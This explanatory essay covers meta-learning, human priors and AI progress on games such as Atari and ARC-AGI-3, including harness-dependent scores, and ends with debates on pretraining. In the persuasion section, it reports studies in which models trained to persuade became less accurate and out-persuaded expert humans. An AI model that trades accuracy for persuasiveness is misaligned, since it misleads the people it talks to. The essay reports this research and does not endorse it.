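Evolution resembles the slow part of meta-learning, and each animal's life resembles the fast part. If the analogy holds, millions of generations of social life could have prepared people to learn quickly about alliances, much as experience in a thousand villages prepares the fish seller.

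The analogy with evolution is loose in several ways. The training algorithm adjusts the weights using the reward from each choice, while natural selection depends only on how many offspring an animal leaves. The network keeps all its weights when it moves to the next village, but a parent passes on only genes, which can't hold the settings of a whole brain. In the usual form of meta-learning, the slow and fast processes optimize the same reward, whereas evolution can give animals rewards quite different from fitness.

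The slow process can also take place within one life. In 1949, the psychologist Harry Harlow reported giving monkeys hundreds of problems, each with two new objects, one of which always had food under it. At first the monkeys needed many tries to learn which object to choose. After about 300 problems, they nearly always chose correctly from the second try, because they could work out the right object from the result of the first. By then each monkey had made fewer than 4,000 choices, roughly what the newcomer's ten encounters a day would give her in a year. In 2018, Wang, Botvinick and colleagues proposed that the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, learns how to learn in this way. They suggested that dopamine slowly adjusts the connections in this region, and that the region's activity then does the fast learning.

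A general rule can be easier to learn than the particular facts it covers, as Charles Kemp, Amy Perfors and Joshua Tenenbaum showed in 2007 with a model of how children might learn. Suppose the newcomer wonders whether members of a family always take the same side in a quarrel or whether everyone chooses alone. She meets three members of each of four families, and within each family all three agree. If people chose alone by tossing a coin, the chance of this would be 1 in 256. If she started by thinking both rules equally likely, she should now be more than 99% sure that families side together. After meeting only twelve people, she needs to ask just one member of a fifth family to predict which side the others will take.

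So a learner can acquire some foundations within its lifetime. But the newcomer still had to recognise families and sides, and to think of the rule.

### What prior knowledge is worth

In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured how much prior knowledge helps people play a video game. They altered the game to hide different kinds of visual information, such as what an object was or whether it was an object at all. Players finished the original game in about 2 minutes but needed more than 20 when some kinds of information were hidden.

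Players depended heavily on very general expectations, such as that objects matter and that things that look alike behave alike. Spelke would count some of these as core knowledge. But nobody is born knowing what a ladder or a key is for, so players must have learned some of what helped them. The experiment shows how much these expectations help adults, but not where they came from. It probably underestimates how much they help, since people playing the altered versions still knew what a game was and that it had a goal.

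Artificial agents started without any of this, so they needed far more practice than people to learn Atari games. In 2015, Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind described DQN, a program that learned 49 Atari games from the screen and the score. It practised each game for the equivalent of about 38 days of continuous play. The professional game tester they compared it with had practised each game for about two hours.

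Some researchers responded by building in more knowledge. In 2021, Pedro Tsividis and colleagues described EMPA, a theory-based learner. It assumed that a game contains objects, that some of them are agents with goals, and that a few short rules govern what happens when objects touch. It looked for rules that explained what happened in the game and used them to plan. On 90 simple games in the style of Atari, it learned about as fast as people. However, the researchers gave it a list of objects at each step, so it did not have to find them on the screen.

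Other researchers kept general learners and improved how they learned. Łukasz Kaiser and colleagues introduced a test in 2019, now called Atari 100k, that allows an agent only 100,000 decisions per game, or about two hours of play. By 2021, EfficientZero, a program by Weirui Ye and colleagues, could beat the human tester on more than half of the test's 26 games. Without first training on anything else, it learned to predict the results of its moves and used those predictions to plan.

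The experience needed to play at this level therefore fell by a factor of more than 400 in six years, mostly because of better learning methods. The thousands of years of play that OpenAI Five needed for Dota 2 might shrink in the same way.

### Unfamiliar games in 2026

A better test for a learner with good foundations is a game it has never seen. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that designs tests of AI, released a set of 135 such games in March 2026. In these games, described in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has a handful of possible actions. Nobody explains the rules or says what counts as winning. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

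The designers tried to limit the knowledge a player needs to something close to Spelke's core knowledge: objects, simple geometry and physics, and the idea that some things pursue goals. They left out words, numbers and familiar pictures. They checked that a million random moves would not solve any level after the first, so a player has to work out the rules. They tested each game on ten members of the public and kept it only if at least two finished every level. In this sense people can solve all the games, although many individuals fail some of them.

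The score depends on how few actions the player needs. For each completed level it is

(actions taken by a typical successful person / actions taken by the AI)²

with a cap slightly above 1. An AI that takes twice as many actions as people gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Thinking costs nothing, and only moves in the game count. Later levels carry more weight, and an unfinished level scores zero. In one game, people took fewer than five actions to finish the first level and about 50 to finish the sixth, so a learner that needs millions of attempts has no chance.

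Frontier models did very badly at first. In the spring, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 only 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Then the scores rose quickly:

| Time in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| Early July | GPT-5.6 | 7.78% |
| Late July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

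A score of 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra also circulated widely. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports both figures, which come from different harnesses, the software that connects a model to the game. With the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from turn to turn and condenses long conversations.

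TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compare the 99.9% with GPT-5.6's earlier score of 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. GPT-5.6 would also have done better with its memory intact. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the effect of the same kind of change on that model. The standard harness is fairer for comparing models, but the adapter seems closer to how people took the test, since they could remember their thoughts between moves.

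With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after AI could finish the games. By November, ARC Prize listed GPT-6.2 at 100.00%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. The list omits which harness was used for each score and has GPT-6 at 99.95%, so these scores can't be compared with the 62.7% result.

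Some of the improvement may come from practice on similar games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format had become public. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games, Opus 5 improved much less over the previous version. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than its predecessor. A foundation built for one type of game would be much less impressive than a general one, though these results don't prove that Anthropic trained Opus 5 on similar puzzles.

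People can also supply part of the foundation by hand. In *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, Banwait (2026) gave one model the opening level of a game in several forms. Given the grid as numbers, the model used 200 to 300 actions and failed. With a picture it needed 12 to 24 actions, and adding a description of the shapes and the ability to write code reduced that to 6. People take about 10. This was a single trial, but it agrees with what Dubey and colleagues found in people. Banwait then built a program that finds objects, enclosures and symmetries and describes them to a freely available model. The system scored 16.53 on the competition's hidden games, compared with 1.21 for an earlier winner that used a different model.

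Banwait concludes that perception limits models more than planning does. *ARC-AGI-3* had concluded that perception was not the limit, because a hand-made strategy raised one model from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game without changing what it saw. The same strategy left the model at 0% on another game. Both conclusions could be right, since a model might lack different things in different games. In each case, a human designer supplied what was missing.

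By the autumn of 2026, a system could learn an unfamiliar game from no more experience than a person needs, at least with its memory intact. The games are still much simpler than village life. They have fixed rules and, as ARC Prize says, closed-ended goals. No character in them remembers what the player did last week or tells the others about it.

### Social knowledge from text

In pretraining, models like these learn only to predict text, with no separate reward for understanding people. But to predict how a story continues, it helps to know that a woman who has just learned of a betrayal won't ask the traitor for a favour, and that someone who left the room doesn't know what happened there. A pretrained model can also learn from a few examples in its prompt without changing its weights. Pretraining therefore works somewhat like the slow part of meta-learning.

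Training on reward comes afterwards and can be quite short. OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022 started as GPT-3, which had learned from about 300 billion tokens of text, or roughly 225 billion words. At 30,000 words a day, a person would need about 20,500 years, or a few hundred lifetimes, to hear that much. People then wrote example answers and ranked the model's own, and a second network learned to predict their rankings. The model then made about 256,000 attempts at answering, with that network's scores as its reward. At ten attempts a day, this would take 70 years, which would almost fit into a long life.

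Companies now use much more reward training than this, including on tasks with checkable answers. But as Millidge argued, a system learns quickly from reward when the right behaviour is close to what it already does, and pretraining brings a great deal of social behaviour that close.

Evidence on how well language models deal with people has grown quickly. In 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had participants chat for five minutes with a person and a model at the same time, then say which was human. Participants chose GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when the researchers had told it to play a particular character, but only 36% without those instructions. The model could evidently pass as human much more often than it did by default.

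In a study published the same year, Elif Akata and colleagues had models play repeated games. GPT-4 did well in games where looking after itself was enough. But in the prisoner's dilemma, it never cooperated again with a partner who had cheated once. In another game, the two players did best by taking turns getting their preferred outcome. GPT-4 could predict that its partner would alternate but didn't adjust its own choices. It did better when asked to predict the partner's move before choosing. Matthew Riemer and colleagues argued in 2025 that many tests miss this difference between predicting a partner and adapting to one. All of these models are now old, and the mixed groups in Ramesh and colleagues' Hanabi experiment coordinated fairly well, so the weakness may have shrunk.

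Persuasion is a better test because success depends on another person's response. A 2025 study by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues examined political conversations between nearly 77,000 people in Britain and 19 language models. Training models further to persuade made them up to 51% more persuasive, a bigger gain than using a larger model gave. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues released *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a preprint from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford. It reports that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and almost three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

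This is strong evidence that at least one important social skill doesn't require a human upbringing or human-like emotions. It is weaker evidence about alliances, because a canvasser has succeeded once the person gives money, but the newcomer has to live beside the people she persuades, and they may later tell each other what she said.

### What the foundation of a language model shows

These results from language models support general learning in one respect. Nobody designed a module for detecting cheats or understanding false beliefs, and the models learn programming and cookery by the same method. So a system can acquire detailed knowledge of people without starting with any special knowledge of them.

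Language models don't support the claim that one simple reward is enough. Next-word prediction corrects the model at every word, and the words come from people who already had the skills. A model that learns about grudges from millions of novels, letters and arguments is learning from other people's experience, which is more like hearing gossip than finding out alone whom to trust.

A model needed that much text under one particular method, and the Atari results show how far such figures can fall. That amount was enough for a language model, so we can't infer that a child needs anything close to it. But nobody has yet shown the skills of a current language model emerging from a child's share of experience.

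### Experience or pretraining?

AI researchers disagree about whether such a foundation is good. Silver and Sutton think that learning from human data has limits and that agents should learn mainly from the results of their own actions. Sutton went further in a September 2025 interview with Patel, saying that a language model learns what a person would say rather than what will happen, and has no goal in the world by which it could be judged right or wrong. He also denied that imitation is important in how children and animals learn.

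Sutton's first point describes pretraining well, but it applies less to a model later trained with rewards based on whether its programs run or its arguments persuade. His point about imitation fits poorly with the evidence on children. Most of the Nicaraguan adults still failed a false-belief test after more than twenty years of acting and seeing the results.

Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, answered in interviews and posts the following month that animals are a misleading model for a learner that starts with nothing. A newborn zebra can run within minutes, so most of that ability must come from evolution. He called pretraining a "crappy evolution", a practical way of giving a system the starting point that evolution gave animals. But he thought models remember so much that they rely on their memories, and that they might do better with less knowledge if they kept their methods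 of thinking.

The zebra comparison is fair for running but less convincing for social life, because much of what a model learns about people is local knowledge that changes within a few generations. Learning that knowledge through pretraining is closer to cultural learning than to evolution.

In an interview with Patel in November 2025, Ilya Sutskever, another of OpenAI's founders, concluded instead that people probably just have a better general method of learning. He said that models generalise far worse than people do. He accepted that evolution may explain why people learn to see and move so quickly, but pointed out that they also learn mathematics, programming and driving quickly, and that those skills are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them.

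His argument is one of the best for a powerful general learner, but he may give the learning method too much credit. A teenager who learns to drive in ten hours has had 16 years of practice at seeing, moving and predicting what other people will do. She also has a teacher and a car designed for human drivers. The results on ARC-AGI-3 have since weakened his claim about models, at least for small games with fixed rules. But the results on Witness suggest he may still be right about less familiar problems.

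Others would keep a long period of preparation but change what happens in it. In *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining* (2025), Seungwook Han, Jyothish Pari, Samuel Gershman and Pulkit Agrawal argue that predicting text mixes up reasoning with knowledge, so models reason well only about familiar material. The models they tested often failed at easy tasks in obscure programming languages. They propose training a system on reward from the beginning, using artificial tasks that gradually get harder, and keeping most of its knowledge in a separate memory. Their main precedent is Go, where DeepMind's first champion program started from human games and was overtaken by a later one that learned only from self-play.

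This is a form of meta-learning, and it could give a learner habits that are useful anywhere, such as testing a guess before relying on it. But Go is a favourable case because it has two players and one winner, so good play doesn't depend on local customs. Customs do matter in seven-player Diplomacy, and self-play alone prepared DORA badly for games with people. A learner prepared on artificial tasks might reason better than anyone in the fishing village, but it would still have to find out the local customs, such as how soon people expect a favour back.

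Sutskever also raised a problem that none of these proposals addresses. He thinks evolution gave people social desires, such as wanting to be well regarded, as well as ways of learning, and he said he didn't understand how genes could specify anything so abstract. Byrnes's circuits are one attempt to explain this. Pretraining gives a model detailed knowledge of what people want, but companies still choose what to reward it for afterwards.
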